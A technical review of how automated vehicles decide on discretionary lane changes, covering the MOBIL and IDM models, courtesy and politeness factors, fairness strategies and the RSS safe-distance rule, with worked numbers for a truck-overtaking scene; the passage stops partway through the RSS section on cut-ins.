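# Lane changing by automated vehicles in mixed traffic: efficiency, courtesy and response to crash threats

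## What a discretionary lane change is and what makes one good

A lane change is a manoeuvre in which a vehicle moves into a neighbouring lane that runs in the same direction. Drivers do it many times on an ordinary motorway trip, mostly without incident, but it carries risk. Sideswipes, which often result from lane changes, made up 13% of all US crashes in 2019, according to figures cited in *Investigating autonomous vehicle discretionary lane-changing execution behaviour* (Ali, Sharma and Chen, 2024). Automated vehicles, in which software steers, brakes and accelerates instead of a human, have to make the same manoeuvre in mixed traffic, where they share the road with human drivers who may or may not make room.

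Drivers make mandatory lane changes to follow their route, when they need the next exit or their lane is about to end. They make discretionary lane changes to gain speed or better driving conditions. Ali and colleagues consider discretionary changes more complex to judge, because the driver has to work out whether another lane is actually better as well as whether it has room. That seems right, but a discretionary change is also easier in one respect, since the driver can always stay in the current lane. A driver 300 m from an exit must take some gap or miss the exit, and so has a better reason to make another driver brake than one who only wants to go faster.

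### The vehicles, the gaps and the truck scene

The lane a vehicle moves into is its target lane. The vehicle that will be directly ahead of it there is the new leader, and the one directly behind is the new follower. The lead gap is the clear distance forward to the new leader, and the lag gap is the clear distance back to the new follower. Most problems involve the new follower, whose driver did not choose the manoeuvre but has to respond to it. In *Characterizing Lane-Changing Behavior in Mixed Traffic*, Chung, Talebpour and Hamdar (2025) extracted 7,636 lane changes from the sensor recordings of Waymo, a company that runs driverless taxis, and modelled each one as a game between the lane changer and the new follower.

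In a simple case, the truck scene, an automated car is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), 40 m behind a truck doing 22 m/s. The lane to the car's left is clear ahead, and the next car in that lane is 60 m behind the automated car, doing 30 m/s. Nobody follows the automated car in its own lane. If it would otherwise cruise at 25 m/s, staying behind the truck adds about 55 seconds over 10 km.

The usual first measure of danger is time to collision, the time until two vehicles would touch if both kept their present speeds and paths. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles in the EU, gives it for vehicles in line with each other as the distance between them divided by the difference in their speeds. The automated car closes on the truck at 3 m/s, so the time to collision is 40/3, or about 13 seconds.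 If the car moved left at once and stayed at 25 m/s, the new follower would close at 5 m/s, which gives 60/5, or 12 seconds. Neither figure is alarming, but the measure misses some dangers. Two cars 5 m apart at the same speed have no finite time to collision, yet they are unsafe because the one in front may brake.

Suppose the automated car waits for the faster car to pass. At their current speeds, the faster car needs 12 seconds to draw level, and in that time the automated car would close 36 of the 40 m between it and the truck, so it has to slow down. If it slows to 22 m/s at a gentle 1 m/s², the faster car draws level after about eight seconds, and the automated car loses roughly 30 m of progress, or a little over a second, over the whole wait. The automated car could instead start moving over now while accelerating at 1 m/s² to 30 m/s, if the speed limit allows. The lag gap then shrinks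 from 60 m to 47.5 m, and the new follower need not slow to avoid a collision, though its driver may still want more room. If the automated car moves over but stays at 25 m/s, the new follower has to slow by 5 m/s.

### Decision, execution and effect

Ali and colleagues distinguish three levels for studying a discretionary lane change: the decision, which includes the choice of gap; the execution, which is the physical movement; and the impact on traffic in both lanes. *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), a rule on driver assistance from the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), divides the execution into smaller steps. The indicator comes on, the vehicle moves towards the lane line, crosses it and settles in the new lane, and the indicator goes off. The indicator must normally flash for at least 3 seconds before the crossing, which starts when a front tyre passes the line and ends when the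 rear wheels have cleared it.

The measured duration of a lane change therefore depends on when timing starts, which is probably one reason why durations in the studies that Ali and colleagues reviewed range from 0.7 to 21.6 seconds. A vehicle can abandon the change very easily before its wheels reach the line, but this is harder halfway across, when it occupies parts of two lanes and the space it left may have closed.

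### Automated vehicles and driver assistance

Many cars now on sale have driver assistance that can change lanes while a human supervises. The driver must watch the road and remains responsible, even when the system starts the manoeuvre. An automated driving system can perform the entire driving task within the conditions its maker designed it for, and only such a system may allow the driver to stop supervising.

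An assisted lane change and an automated one can look identical from the next lane. Mattas, Vass and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Perspective on Assisted Lane Changes*, tested five driver-assistance cars on an open interstate near Nashville. In some the driver had to request each change, one could also suggest a change and wait for confirmation, and another could start a change by itself. One car took about 5 seconds to change lanes and the others took 7 or more. Such tests are useful for studying the manoeuvre, but their results do not apply directly to automated vehicles. A manufacturer may let an assisted car choose a marginal gap because it assumes an attentive driver will intervene, and an automated vehicle has no such driver.

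### Four tests of a good lane change

A good discretionary lane change should save time. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Projected Attainable Speed Space* that speed alone is a poor measure of this, because 30 km/h may be close to the best possible in heavy congestion and very slow on an open road. They compare a vehicle's speed with the speed it could attain given the vehicles ahead and the lanes available. Chung and colleagues use a simpler measure, the average speed just after the change minus the average speed just before. A change can do well by that measure and still save no time if the new lane clogs half a minute later.

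**Effect on the traffic behind.** A vehicle entering a lane can make the drivers behind it slow down one after another, and in dense traffic this can start a traffic wave, a slowdown that travels backwards through the traffic. In Japanese traffic recordings, Hou, Zou and colleagues (2024), in *On the quantification of the spatiotemporal impact*, found that a discretionary change affected about 5.6 vehicles in the target lane, with a net loss of progress there and a smaller net gain in the original lane. The European Commission requires fully automated vehicles to adapt to surrounding traffic, for example by avoiding disruption to its flow.

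**Courtesy** is the weight a vehicle gives to the inconvenience it causes others. It overlaps with the effect on traffic, but that effect is a physical result, possibly many cars back, while courtesy concerns how the vehicle's software values that result when choosing what to do. The lane-change rule MOBIL expresses courtesy as a number, the politeness factor. UN Regulation 171 instead sets a limit, forbidding a system to propose a manoeuvre that would knowingly make others "unreasonably decelerate or evade the vehicle". Courtesy may also let a pushier driver exploit a courteous one. Chung and colleagues looked for such social dilemmas in their estimated payoffs and found them in about 4% of lane changes from the lane changer's side and 11% from the new follower's. If those estimates are roughly right, courtesy seldom leaves a driver open to exploitation.

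**Readiness to abort or evade.** A crash threat is a situation that will end in a collision unless someone brakes, steers or accelerates soon. The truck scene does not qualify, because the collision would happen only if nobody acted for 13 seconds, and coasting would be enough to prevent it. UNECE defines a "risk of imminent collision" much more narrowly, as one that braking gentler than 5 m/s² cannot prevent. EU rules require an automated vehicle to detect the risk of collision, brake or steer to avoid what it reasonably can, and record any lane change it aborts.

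### How the tests conflict

Saving time for the car conflicts with avoiding delay to the traffic behind whenever the car moves into a slightly faster but crowded lane, because its passenger saves a few seconds while several other people lose some. Saving time conflicts with courtesy in the truck scene, where pulling out at once and staying at 25 m/s saves the automated car about a second but makes the new follower slow by 5 m/s. It also conflicts with readiness, though less obviously. A car that keeps its speed until it is 15 m from the truck loses no time before pulling out, but it then has only 5 seconds before it would hit the truck. If the new follower speeds up and the car has to drop back into its original lane, it has very little room to do so.

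Courtesy to one driver can delay many others. If five cars are close behind the automated car, slowing to 22 m/s to let the left-lane driver pass makes all five slow as well. Readiness can also hurt traffic, since a car that pauses astride the lane line to recheck the gap can still go back but holds up two lanes while it waits. Courtesy and readiness can conflict too. Suppose the truck sheds its load when the automated car is too close to stop, and the only escape is to the left, which will make the new follower brake hard. Software that gave that driver's inconvenience its everyday weight might delay the escape, so a crash threat has to change the weights. The EU rules likewise give the highest priority to protecting human life.

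The Nashville tests recorded several of these conflicts on a real road. Mattas and colleagues had enough data to examine how three of the cars affected an instrumented vehicle behind them, and all three made assisted lane changes that led its driver to slow. One of these changes forced the driver to brake harder than 3 m/s². People in the vehicles judged the situation unsafe, and the team chose not to try to reproduce it. The human drivers in the study also moved into gaps smaller than UN Regulation 171 would allow, so the comparison does not entirely favour human drivers. The researchers note that even the milder decelerations can grow as they travel back through congested traffic.

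### Overcaution and overboldness

Overcaution is caution that loses time, disrupts others or creates new risk without an equal gain in safety. Overboldness is saving time by putting risk or inconvenience on other people out of proportion to the gain. Both definitions require weighing gains against harms, so they are harder to apply than they sound.

Zhao and colleagues call overly conservative yielding a key obstacle to the deployment of automated vehicles. They cite a simulation by Garg and Bouroche in which conflicts between vehicles fell substantially but average travel time rose by 2.6% when 70% of vehicles were connected and automated. Whether that delay reflects overcaution depends on whether a less cautious setting could have kept most of the safety gain. Similarly, the larger lead and lag gaps that Ali and colleagues found for automated vehicles may be prudent, or the last few metres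 may add delay and very little safety. In the truck scene, a car that turned down the 60 m lag gap once would lose about a second, which is hard to call overcaution, but turning down every such gap for 10 km would be a much clearer case.

A draft UN regulation on automated driving includes a requirement about unreasonable disruption to traffic, and in April 2026 the UK proposed guidance on how to interpret it. The proposal, as summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), is that the requirement should allow normal interaction, such as joining from an on-ramp or waiting at an unprotected turn, even though other road users then have to adapt their speed. On that reading, causing some inconvenience is part of ordinary driving, and a car that always avoided it would be overcautious.

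### Kinds of evidence

UN News reported in *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) that the draft regulation requires performance at least equal to that of a competent human driver, and that manufacturers must support their case with simulation, track tests and real-world trials. The regulation is not yet in force. The countries concerned have six months from 30 July 2026 to object, according to a United Nations notice (2026).

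Asking for several kinds of evidence is sensible, because each has gaps. Chung and colleagues review field experiments on human reactions, including one with nine drivers and another with 18 participants. Their own study avoids such small samples by using thousands of recorded lane changes, but they warn of inaccuracies in the Waymo data and present their work mainly as a method.

| Kind of evidence | What it can show | What it cannot show by itself |
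|---|---|---|
| Theory and safety rules | What follows from stated speeds, gaps and reaction times | Whether real drivers and vehicles fit the assumptions |
| Recordings of traffic | What vehicles did, and what happened around them | What would have happened without the lane change |
| Simulation | Results of many repeated runs, including dangerous ones | Effects of behaviour missing from the driver models |
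| Emergency tests | How fast and how well a vehicle responds to a staged threat | How often such threats arise in service |
| Experiments with people | How passengers and other drivers feel and react | How they behave after months of familiarity |
| Crash statistics | Whether a fleet crashes more or less than a comparison group | Which driving habit made the difference |
| Reports from fleets in service | Problems and design changes that tests did not anticipate | How common a problem is, when reporting is selective |

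## Theory: when a lane change is worth making

Traffic engineers wrote the first formal rules for lane changing to make simulated drivers behave sensibly. In *A model for the structure of lane-changing decisions*, Gipps (1986) put the questions a city driver faces before changing lanes into a fixed order. He considered the order crucial and the exact formulas replaceable. The driver's decision depends on whether a change is possible, necessary and desirable, as Rahman, Chowdhury and colleagues (2013) explain in *Review of Microscopic Lane-Changing Models and Future Research Opportunities*. Far from the next turn, the driver can look for a faster lane. At middle distance, the driver ignores chances to go faster, and close to the turn, the driver cares only about getting into the correct lane or the one next to it. A change counts as possible if it requires no harder braking than the driver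 will accept, and drivers accept harder braking when the need is urgent.

In the truck scene, no turn is near, the gap is adequate and the left lane is faster, so a driver following Gipps's rules moves into it. The rules don't account for the inconvenience to the new follower. Rahman and colleagues also criticise them for treating all drivers alike and omitting the negotiation that happens in congestion, where one driver makes room or another forces a way in.

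A later model by Hidas, described in the same review, includes courtesy by the new follower. After the lane changer signals, the new follower gives way if the speed it must lose is small enough, given its driver's aggressiveness and the urgency of the request. Hidas checked the model against four hours of video from central Sydney and found that vehicle paths alone often did not show whether the new follower had made room willingly, a problem for any attempt to measure courtesy from recordings.

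### MOBIL and its two conditions

Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, explain the idea behind MOBIL ("minimizing overall braking induced by lane changes"), a rule they had published the year before. The rule measures every driver's advantage as a change in acceleration, which accounts for both the size of the gap and the speed of the new leader. A driver who could accelerate more in the next lane is better off there.

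Call the lane changer m, the new follower n and the old follower o, which is the vehicle behind m in the original lane. A is a vehicle's acceleration if m stays where it is, and A′ is its acceleration just after m has moved. The safety condition is

A′ₙ ≥ −B

where B is the hardest braking that the change may force on the new follower, roughly 4 m/s². Treiber and Kesting (2010), in *An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator*, write the incentive condition in a form equivalent to

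(A′ₘ − Aₘ) + p [(A′ₙ − Aₙ) + (A′ₒ − Aₒ)] > h

The first bracket is the lane changer's own gain. The square bracket adds up what the two followers gain or lose, and the politeness factor p sets how much that counts. The threshold h prevents lane changes for a trivial advantage. In countries where drivers must keep right, another constant makes moving left harder and moving right easier.

With p = 0, the driver is an egoist who still respects the safety condition. Treiber and Kesting note that most other lane-changing models amount to this. With p = 1, the driver changes lanes only if the three vehicles together gain. *Collective behavior and emergent risks* (2017) uses values above 1 for altruists, who accept a personal loss to help the drivers behind, and negative values for malicious drivers, who deliberately make those behind them brake. Simulators usually set p between 0 and 0.5.

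### The Intelligent Driver Model

MOBIL needs a second model to supply the accelerations. The usual choice is the Intelligent Driver Model, or IDM, which Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing introduced in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*. In its common form it is

A = a [1 − (v/v₀)⁴ − (d/s)²]

d = s₀ + vT + vΔv / (2√(ab))

Here v is the vehicle's speed, v₀ its driver's desired speed, s the clear distance to the vehicle ahead and Δv the speed at which that distance is closing. The constant a is the maximum acceleration and b is the comfortable braking deceleration. The desired gap d consists of a standstill gap s₀, the distance covered in the desired time gap T, and an extra allowance when the vehicle is catching up with the one ahead.

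On an empty road the last term in the first equation vanishes and the driver accelerates towards v₀. When the actual gap is smaller than the desired one, (d/s)² exceeds 1 and the driver brakes. Squaring the ratio makes the braking firm. An IDM driver who approaches a stationary obstacle fast, and must brake at some steady rate to stop in time, brakes at roughly that rate squared, divided by b. If b is 2 m/s², a driver who needs 1 m/s² starts gently at 0.5 m/s², while one who needs 4 m/s² brakes at 8 m/s². This keeps the simulated drivers from colliding, though it can make them look jumpy.

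Treiber and colleagues tested IDM on congestion on German freeways, and it reproduced the general pattern of the jams. They studied only single-lane traffic and phenomena in which lane changes are unimportant. Treiber and Kesting later warned that IDM drivers overreact when another car cuts in and leaves them a very small gap. MOBIL usually uses IDM to estimate the new follower's loss, so it relies on a model with a known weakness in that situation.

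### The truck scene in numbers

Both cars in the truck scene have a desired speed of 33.3 m/s (120 km/h), a time gap of 1.5 s, a standstill gap of 2 m, a maximum acceleration of 1 m/s² and comfortable braking of 2 m/s². The braking limit B is 4 m/s² and the threshold h is 0.1 m/s². The speeds are still 25 m/s for the automated car, 22 m/s for the truck and 30 m/s for the new follower, and there is no old follower.

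The automated car behind the truck has a desired gap of 2 + 37.5 + 26.5 = 66 m, but its actual gap is 40 m. Once the automated car has moved in front of the new follower, the follower's desired gap is 2 + 45 + 53 = 100 m, but its actual gap is 60 m.

| Vehicle | Acceleration if the car stays (m/s²) | Acceleration if it moves (m/s²) | Change (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automated car | −2.04 | +0.68 | +2.72 |
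| New follower | +0.34 | −2.44 | −2.78 |

The new follower would brake at 2.44 m/s², within the limit of 4 m/s², so the change meets the safety condition. The incentive condition becomes 2.72 − 2.78p > 0.1, which holds for any p below about 0.94. A purely egoistic car (p = 0) would therefore change lanes, as would a car with p = 0.5, but a car that gives the other driver's loss the same weight as its own gain (p = 1) would narrowly fail the condition and wait.

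At present speeds, the new follower will be within about 48 m in 2.4 seconds. The safety condition then fails, and the car has to wait whatever its politeness factor. If both cars were travelling at 25 m/s, the same condition would accept a lag gap of only 18 m, because the follower would not be closing in. Judging whether a gap that small is safe if someone brakes hard requires worst-case distance rules, which MOBIL does not contain.

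Politeness can also make a car change lanes when it gains nothing. *Modeling lane-changing decisions with MOBIL* describes a "pushy" driver who gets a slower driver ahead to change lanes. Suppose the automated car is later cruising in the left lane at 25 m/s, and the right lane is empty. A driver who wants to go faster is following 39.5 m behind at the same speed. Moving right doesn't benefit the automated car, but it raises the other driver's acceleration by 1 m/s², so the automated car moves over if p is above 0.1.

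### How much the number means

The flip at p = 0.94 is approximate, because it depends on the model and its parameters. With the maximum acceleration of 1.4 m/s² that Kesting and colleagues give for a normal driver, the flip moves to 0.99. With Treiber and Kesting's variant of the IDM, which corrects the original's overlong gaps near the desired speed, it comes at 1.09. A car with p = 1 would therefore pull out under the variant but wait under the original model in the same scene.

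The type of driver behind matters even more. Kesting and colleagues describe an aggressive driver with a 1 s time gap and brisk acceleration and braking, and a timid one with a 1.8 s time gap, a 4 m standstill gap and comfortable braking of only 1 m/s². With the same gap and speeds, the flip point rises to about 1.24 if the aggressive driver is behind the automated car. The timid driver would brake at about 4.6 m/s², so the safety condition rules out the change. An automated car seldom has data on which type of driver is behind it.

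Because the lane is clear ahead of whichever car leads it, the desired speed cancels out of both changes in acceleration. The decision is therefore the same for a car with a desired speed of 25 m/s as for one with a desired speed of 33 m/s. It depends on how close the car is to the truck. If the truck had been 60 m ahead instead of 40 m, all else equal, the decision would have flipped at 0.40. A car that decides late therefore has a stronger case for inconveniencing the other driver, which conflicts with the usual meaning of courtesy.

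MOBIL also evaluates the manoeuvre at a single instant. It assumes the automated car enters at 25 m/s and ignores any later acceleration, although if the car sped up to 30 m/s, the new follower would not need to brake to avoid a collision. Even if the automated car stayed at 25 m/s, the new follower could avoid contact by braking at about 0.2 m/s². The model gives 2.44 m/s² because it assumes the follower wants to restore a comfortable distance quickly. The IDM overstates the discomfort of keeping the automated car behind the truck in much the same way, so the two errors partly cancel here, but they may not in other scenes.

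MOBIL is still useful because it requires a designer to state how much other people's losses count, and it shows whether a change in the gap or the speed difference makes a lane change more or less worthwhile. The politeness factor is best treated as a setting to tune and test, because none of its values corresponds to a fixed amount of consideration on the road.

### Do human drivers behave this way?

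MOBIL describes human drivers poorly. According to *NOVA* (2026), it reached 37.6% balanced accuracy on NGSIM, a set of US traffic recordings, in a three-outcome task where guessing would score about 33%. A newer rule, which software derived from the data, reached 67.4% on vehicles not used to derive it. Adjusting MOBIL's parameters to fit real drivers might narrow the difference, but researchers often use standard values instead. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) gives two reasons: only 5,600 of the roughly 14,000 lane changes in its dataset are complete, and any error in the car-following model would carry over into the fitted lane-change rule.

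*Evaluation of the Energy Efficiency in a Mixed Traffic with Automated Vehicles* (Gong, Guo and colleagues, 2018) estimated the politeness factor implied by each of 31,654 occasions in real driving in Michigan when a vehicle cut in ahead of an instrumented car. Most values lay between −1 and 1.

A completed lane change gives only a bound on politeness. A driver who pulled out in the truck scene would have shown a p below 0.94, but the actual value could be 0.9 or zero. A driver who slows down to reach an exit, and makes the car behind slow too, fits the formula only with a negative p, so a negative value doesn't necessarily indicate malice. The sample was not limited to discretionary changes, so it could include such drivers. The researchers also left out the old follower because their instruments could not detect that driver.

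The same study gave its simulated driver a memory, which MOBIL lacks. The driver adds up the shortfall between desired and actual speed while stuck behind a slower vehicle, and looks for a way past once the total exceeds a patience limit. In one run, an automated car drove between two traffic lights at about 14 m/s to save fuel. The driver behind had a politeness factor of 1 but ran out of patience, overtook and cut back in, and the automated car missed its green light. When the automated car drove at about 18 m/s, the driver stayed behind it. The faster plan improved fuel economy by more than 12% compared with stopping at the light. This is a single simulated case, but it illustrates how a car that is too slow for the people behind it can cause lane changes.

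### Courtesy compared with what?

MOBIL compares the new follower's acceleration before and after the change. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2018), in *Courteous Autonomous Cars*, compare whole short plans instead. Their automated car chooses the plan with the lowest total cost:

total cost = own cost + λ × courtesy cost

courtesy cost = max(0, human's cost under this plan − human's cost in the alternative)

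A driver's cost rises with things such as jerky movement, closeness to other cars and departure from the desired speed. The weight λ is similar to the politeness factor. Because the formula takes the maximum with zero, the automated car is penalised for making the human worse off than in the alternative but is not rewarded for making the human better off. Sun and colleagues justify this by the finding in psychology that people feel losses more strongly than gains. The formula also keeps the car from being penalised for trouble it did not cause.

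The result then depends on the alternative used for comparison, and they try three. In the first, the automated car is not on the road. In the second, it does all it can to help the human driver, even if that holds up other traffic. In the third, which is the most modest, it continues as it was.

In an ordinary lane change, all three comparisons give the same result, because in each the human driver would have continued undisturbed. The results differ when a human driver wants to turn right into the path of an automated car that is going straight on. If the comparison is with the automated car carrying on, the human would have had to wait anyway, so the automated car goes first and counts as perfectly courteous. Under either of the other two comparisons, the automated car slows and lets the human go.

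The earlier left-lane case shows that choosing the alternative for comparison means deciding who has a claim to the road. An automated car is cruising at 25 m/s with an impatient driver behind it. If the alternative is that the car carries on as before, staying in the lane does the other driver no harm, and courtesy gives the car no reason to move over. If the alternative is a road without the automated car, every second it stays in the lane counts as harm to the driver behind. Drivers in countries with a keep-right rule would probably find the second judgement more natural. MOBIL leads to the same judgement because its calculation includes other drivers' gains.

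Sun and colleagues ran their lane-change simulations at one-tenth scale. When both cars started at 0.85 m/s, equivalent to about 31 km/h at full size, a selfish automated car cut in with a small gap and the human driver braked. As λ rose, the gap grew until the human could keep a constant speed. When both cars started at 0.9 m/s, the selfish car accelerated and cut in, while the courteous one slowed down and merged behind the human. The formula more or less guaranteed the growing gap. The switch to merging behind is more interesting, because nobody had written a rule for when the car should give up going first.

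These simulations differ greatly from motorway driving, because the cars planned only one second ahead and the automated car knew the human's cost function exactly. In the truck scene, the new follower is 12 seconds away, so it would barely affect a one-second plan.

The researchers also tested whether courtesy helps explain how people change lanes. They took 153 left lane changes recorded on Interstate 80 in California and used 100 of them to fit two cost functions, one with a courtesy term and one without. They then compared the resulting paths with the other 53 lane changes. The function with the courtesy term produced paths closer to the human ones and left larger gaps for the driver behind. Because those 53 lane changes were not used in the fitting, the closer match is less likely to be a result of the extra term fitting noise. However, drivers may leave more room because they are worried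 about being hit, and it is hard to tell that motive from courtesy using a recorded path.

### Inferring how selfish a driver is

An automated car has to guess how much other drivers care about it, as well as decide how much it cares about them. Social value orientation, an idea from social psychology that Schwarting and colleagues applied to automated driving in 2019, puts this on a scale of angles. An agent with angle φ acts to maximise

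utility = cos φ × own reward + sin φ × other's reward

At 0° the agent cares only about its own reward, at 45° it weighs both rewards equally, and at 90° it cares only about the other's. Below 0° it gains from the other's loss. Dividing by cos φ leaves the agent's own reward plus tan φ times the other's, so for angles below 90° tan φ acts as a politeness factor. The decision in the truck scene flips at p = 0.94, which corresponds to an angle of about 43°. *Social Coordination and Altruism in Autonomous Driving* (2021) also links the angle to the politeness factor in its MOBIL model of human drivers, and draws each driver's angle from a distribution based on data.

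An automated car can estimate another driver's angle while driving by finding the value that best explains the driver's behaviour. In the truck scene, a higher angle becomes more likely if the left-lane driver eases off when the automated car's indicator comes on, and a lower one if the driver accelerates to close the gap. The automated car can then predict whether this particular driver will make room, which it could not do with a fixed politeness factor.

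The estimate may be unreliable, though, because a driver who eases off might have seen brake lights further ahead. Hidas's difficulty in telling willing from unwilling concessions applies here too, and an automated car has only a few seconds of evidence. Wrongly judging a driver to be selfish loses the car a little time, but if it wrongly assumes generosity, it may pull out in front of someone who has no intention of slowing. It therefore makes sense to let the inferred angle influence which gaps the car prefers, but not the safety condition.

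### Who counts as "others"?

MOBIL accounts for two other vehicles, while the courtesy cost of Sun and colleagues accounts for one. They acknowledge that a car may be unable to be courteous to everyone on a real road. In one of their simulations, an automated car had to use the oncoming lane to get round a blockage. With a high courtesy weight, it reversed to hold back the car behind it so that the oncoming human could pass freely. This helped the oncoming driver but hindered the driver behind, whom the formula did not count.

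A lane change can also affect drivers much further back. In the traffic wave that Kesting and colleagues simulated, each driver behind the lane changer had to slow a little more than the one ahead, until someone far back stopped. Treiber and Kesting point out that the driver who causes such a breakdown is unaffected by it and probably never learns of it. Hou and colleagues similarly criticize MOBIL for assessing only the immediate follower at one instant, when the disturbances they measured in the target lane lasted about 24 seconds on average.

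A rough calculation shows when making room for one driver is worth the delay to those behind. Suppose an automated car leads ten other cars in the left lane, all at 30 m/s and 47 m apart. A driver stuck at 22 m/s behind a truck wants to pull out 47 m ahead of the automated car. If the automated car refuses, the driver waits about 72 seconds for all eleven cars to pass.

Suppose the driver pulls out and accelerates at 1 m/s² to 30 m/s. The automated car has to drop back 32 m to keep its distance, which delays it by about 1.1 seconds and delays each of the ten cars behind it by about the same. Making room is worthwhile because the total delay is 12 seconds, while the driver saves 19 seconds by not waiting.

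If the driver instead speeds up only to 25 m/s and takes 29 seconds to pass the truck before moving back, each of the eleven cars loses nearly 5 seconds, or 53 seconds in total, to save the driver about 9. The automated car's courtesy would have delayed ten other people to help one. These figures are only a guide, because they assume that the delay passes down the line unchanged and that nobody moves out of it. But a politeness factor applied to the nearest car would capture almost none of the difference.

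The delay to the drivers behind also depends on what they were going to do anyway. In the original truck scene, cars following the automated car lose little time if it slows to let the left-lane driver pass, because the truck would soon have slowed them. They lose more if they were about to overtake as well. Software that includes every driver's delay therefore has to predict every driver's plans, and its estimates become less reliable with each car further back.

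### Is it fair if automated cars always give way?

The total time saved does not show who loses time. In the better of the two column examples, making room saves time overall, but a passenger whose car makes room at every truck loses a little each time and may get nothing back. Jiang, Xie and Evans (2023), in *A simulation study of cooperative and autonomous vehicles (CAV)*, raise this objection to control systems that optimise traffic as a whole. Near roadworks, such a system may keep total travel time down by repeatedly making cars in the open lane yield to cars in the closed one.

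They give the decision to the new follower and compare five strategies. The table shows each strategy applied to a version of the truck scene in which the lane changer is already stuck at 22 m/s and the new follower is travelling at 30 m/s. Both would travel at 25 m/s after the change, and the speed limit is 33.3 m/s. The courtesy level ranges from 0 to 1.

| Strategy | The new follower gives way if | Result in the truck scene |
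|---|---|---|
| Egoism | its own loss of speed is less than its courtesy level times the speed limit | Yes, if the level is above 0.15 |
| Altruism | the lane changer's gain in speed is less than that same product | Yes, if the level is above 0.09 |
| Local utilitarianism | the two speeds add up to more than before | No: 50 m/s instead of 52 |
| Local maximin | the lower of the two speeds rises | Yes: from 22 to 25 m/s |
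| Local egalitarianism | the two speeds end up closer to the average on the network | Yes, if that average is below 33.5 m/s |

The strategies lead to different decisions in an ordinary situation, and no traffic measurement can settle which is right. If the lane changer accelerated to 30 m/s instead, a driver following local utilitarianism would also give way. The altruism strategy is odd because a driver using it refuses to give way exactly when the other driver has the most to gain.

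Jiang and colleagues simulated the strategies on a motorway corridor with roadworks and three sections where joining and leaving traffic cross, running each strategy ten times at each of three traffic levels. Local utilitarianism gave the highest average speed, the gentlest braking and the fairest results. Local egalitarianism did reasonably well until traffic became heavy, when it produced the least fair result of all. Once the average speed had fallen, letting a car in tended to raise that car's speed above the average, so vehicles following the strategy did not let it in, the queue grew and the average fell further.

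A mixture of courteous and uncooperative cars did worse than a uniform population with the same average courtesy. In one or two of the ten runs, no vehicle gave way, and cars trying to change lanes averaged less than 5 m/s. The researchers based the mixture on a survey in which 182 people judged whether an automated vehicle should sacrifice its passenger to save ten pedestrians. That survey is a doubtful guide to how people feel about letting someone merge, though the harm done by a few uncooperative cars may not depend much on the exact mixture.

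The fairness measure is narrower than the objection that prompted it. It applies the Gini coefficient, a standard measure of inequality, to vehicle speeds. A low value means that vehicles travel at similar speeds, which can be true even if the same passengers give way every time, as long as each concession is small. Every vehicle in the simulation was also automated and able to send and receive requests, so the results do not cover traffic in which automated cars yield and human drivers do not.

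A car that always gives way in mixed traffic effectively has an unlimited politeness factor and gives no weight to its own passenger's time. That is hard to justify as fair, especially when human drivers can learn to take advantage of it. Sun and colleagues suggest that designers might make automated cars more courteous than people, particularly when nobody is on board, and their argument is a good one for an empty car. When the car has a passenger, counting everyone's delay equally is a more defensible starting point, with some allowance for those who have already waited a long time.

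Jiang and colleagues propose a scheme in which vehicles earn credits for giving way and spend them when they are in a hurry. They acknowledge that a vehicle could slow down on purpose to create an attractive gap and earn credits for it. Human drivers without the equipment could not earn or spend credits, so in mixed traffic the scheme would cover only some road users.

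## Safety rules: how large a gap is large enough

MOBIL's safety condition does not cover the case where the car that has just moved over brakes hard. Mobileye, an Intel company that develops driving systems, has published a rule that does, called Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS). United Nations vehicle regulations contain a more permissive rule, which is based on the assumption that the car moving over keeps its speed and the new follower brakes moderately. In the truck scene, the lag gap is 60 m. RSS with plausible values requires about 120 m, and the UN formula requires about 31 m.

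### Deriving a distance from the worst case

Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017) proposed RSS in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, partly because they thought that counting miles could not prove a vehicle safe. They estimated the chance of a fatal accident at about one in a million per hour of human driving. They calculated that an automated vehicle would need to drive 30 million miles to show that it was as safe as a human driver and 30 billion to show that it was a thousand times safer. Any change to its planning software would restart the count. They did not expect simulation to help much, because a new version of the software might confuse human drivers in ways that simulated drivers do not reproduce.

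They also ruled out promising that a car will never be in a crash, since a car with traffic on all sides cannot stop others from hitting it. They aim for a car that never causes a crash and allows for other people's reasonable mistakes.

In the simplest case, one car follows another. The front car suddenly brakes as hard as it can, and the driver behind takes a moment to react. Let v₁ be the rear car's speed and v₂ the front car's.

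1. During the response time ρ, the rear car may still be accelerating at up to a. It covers v₁ρ + ½aρ² and reaches a speed of v₁ + aρ.
2. It then brakes at b₁ or harder, and covers at most (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) before it stops.
3. The front car brakes at b₂ at most, so it covers at least v₂²/(2b₂).

The required distance d is what the rear car covers minus what the front car covers, or zero if that is negative:

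d = v₁ρ + ½aρ² + (v₁ + aρ)²/(2b₁) − v₂²/(2b₂)

Comparing the stopping points is enough because the front car brakes harder. Once the two speeds are equal, the front car is slower from then on, and the gap shrinks until both stop. The gap is therefore smallest either at the start or when both cars have stopped.

In the truck scene, the new follower is the rear car at 30 m/s and the automated car is the front car at 25 m/s. If the follower accelerates at 2 m/s² during a 1 s response time and then brakes at 4 m/s², it covers 31 m before braking, reaching 32 m/s, and another 128 m while braking. If the automated car brakes at 8 m/s², it stops in 39 m, so the required gap is 31 + 128 − 39 = 120 m.

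When the distance falls below d, RSS classes the situation as dangerous. The rear driver must start braking at b₁ or harder within the response time and continue until the distance is safe again. Because d is long enough for this response to prevent a collision, a driver who starts at a safe distance and always responds this way never hits the car in front. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) confirmed this result with a theorem prover, software that checks each step of a proof, and proved that the rule is optimal for cars in line. The proof holds only while the front car brakes no harder than b₂, and the driver behind cannot know that car's true braking limit.

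### What RSS requires of a car cutting in

Two cars collide only if they are too close both lengthways and sideways, so a situation counts as dangerous only when both distances are unsafe. The safe sideways distance allows for each car drifting towards the other during the response time and then straightening up.

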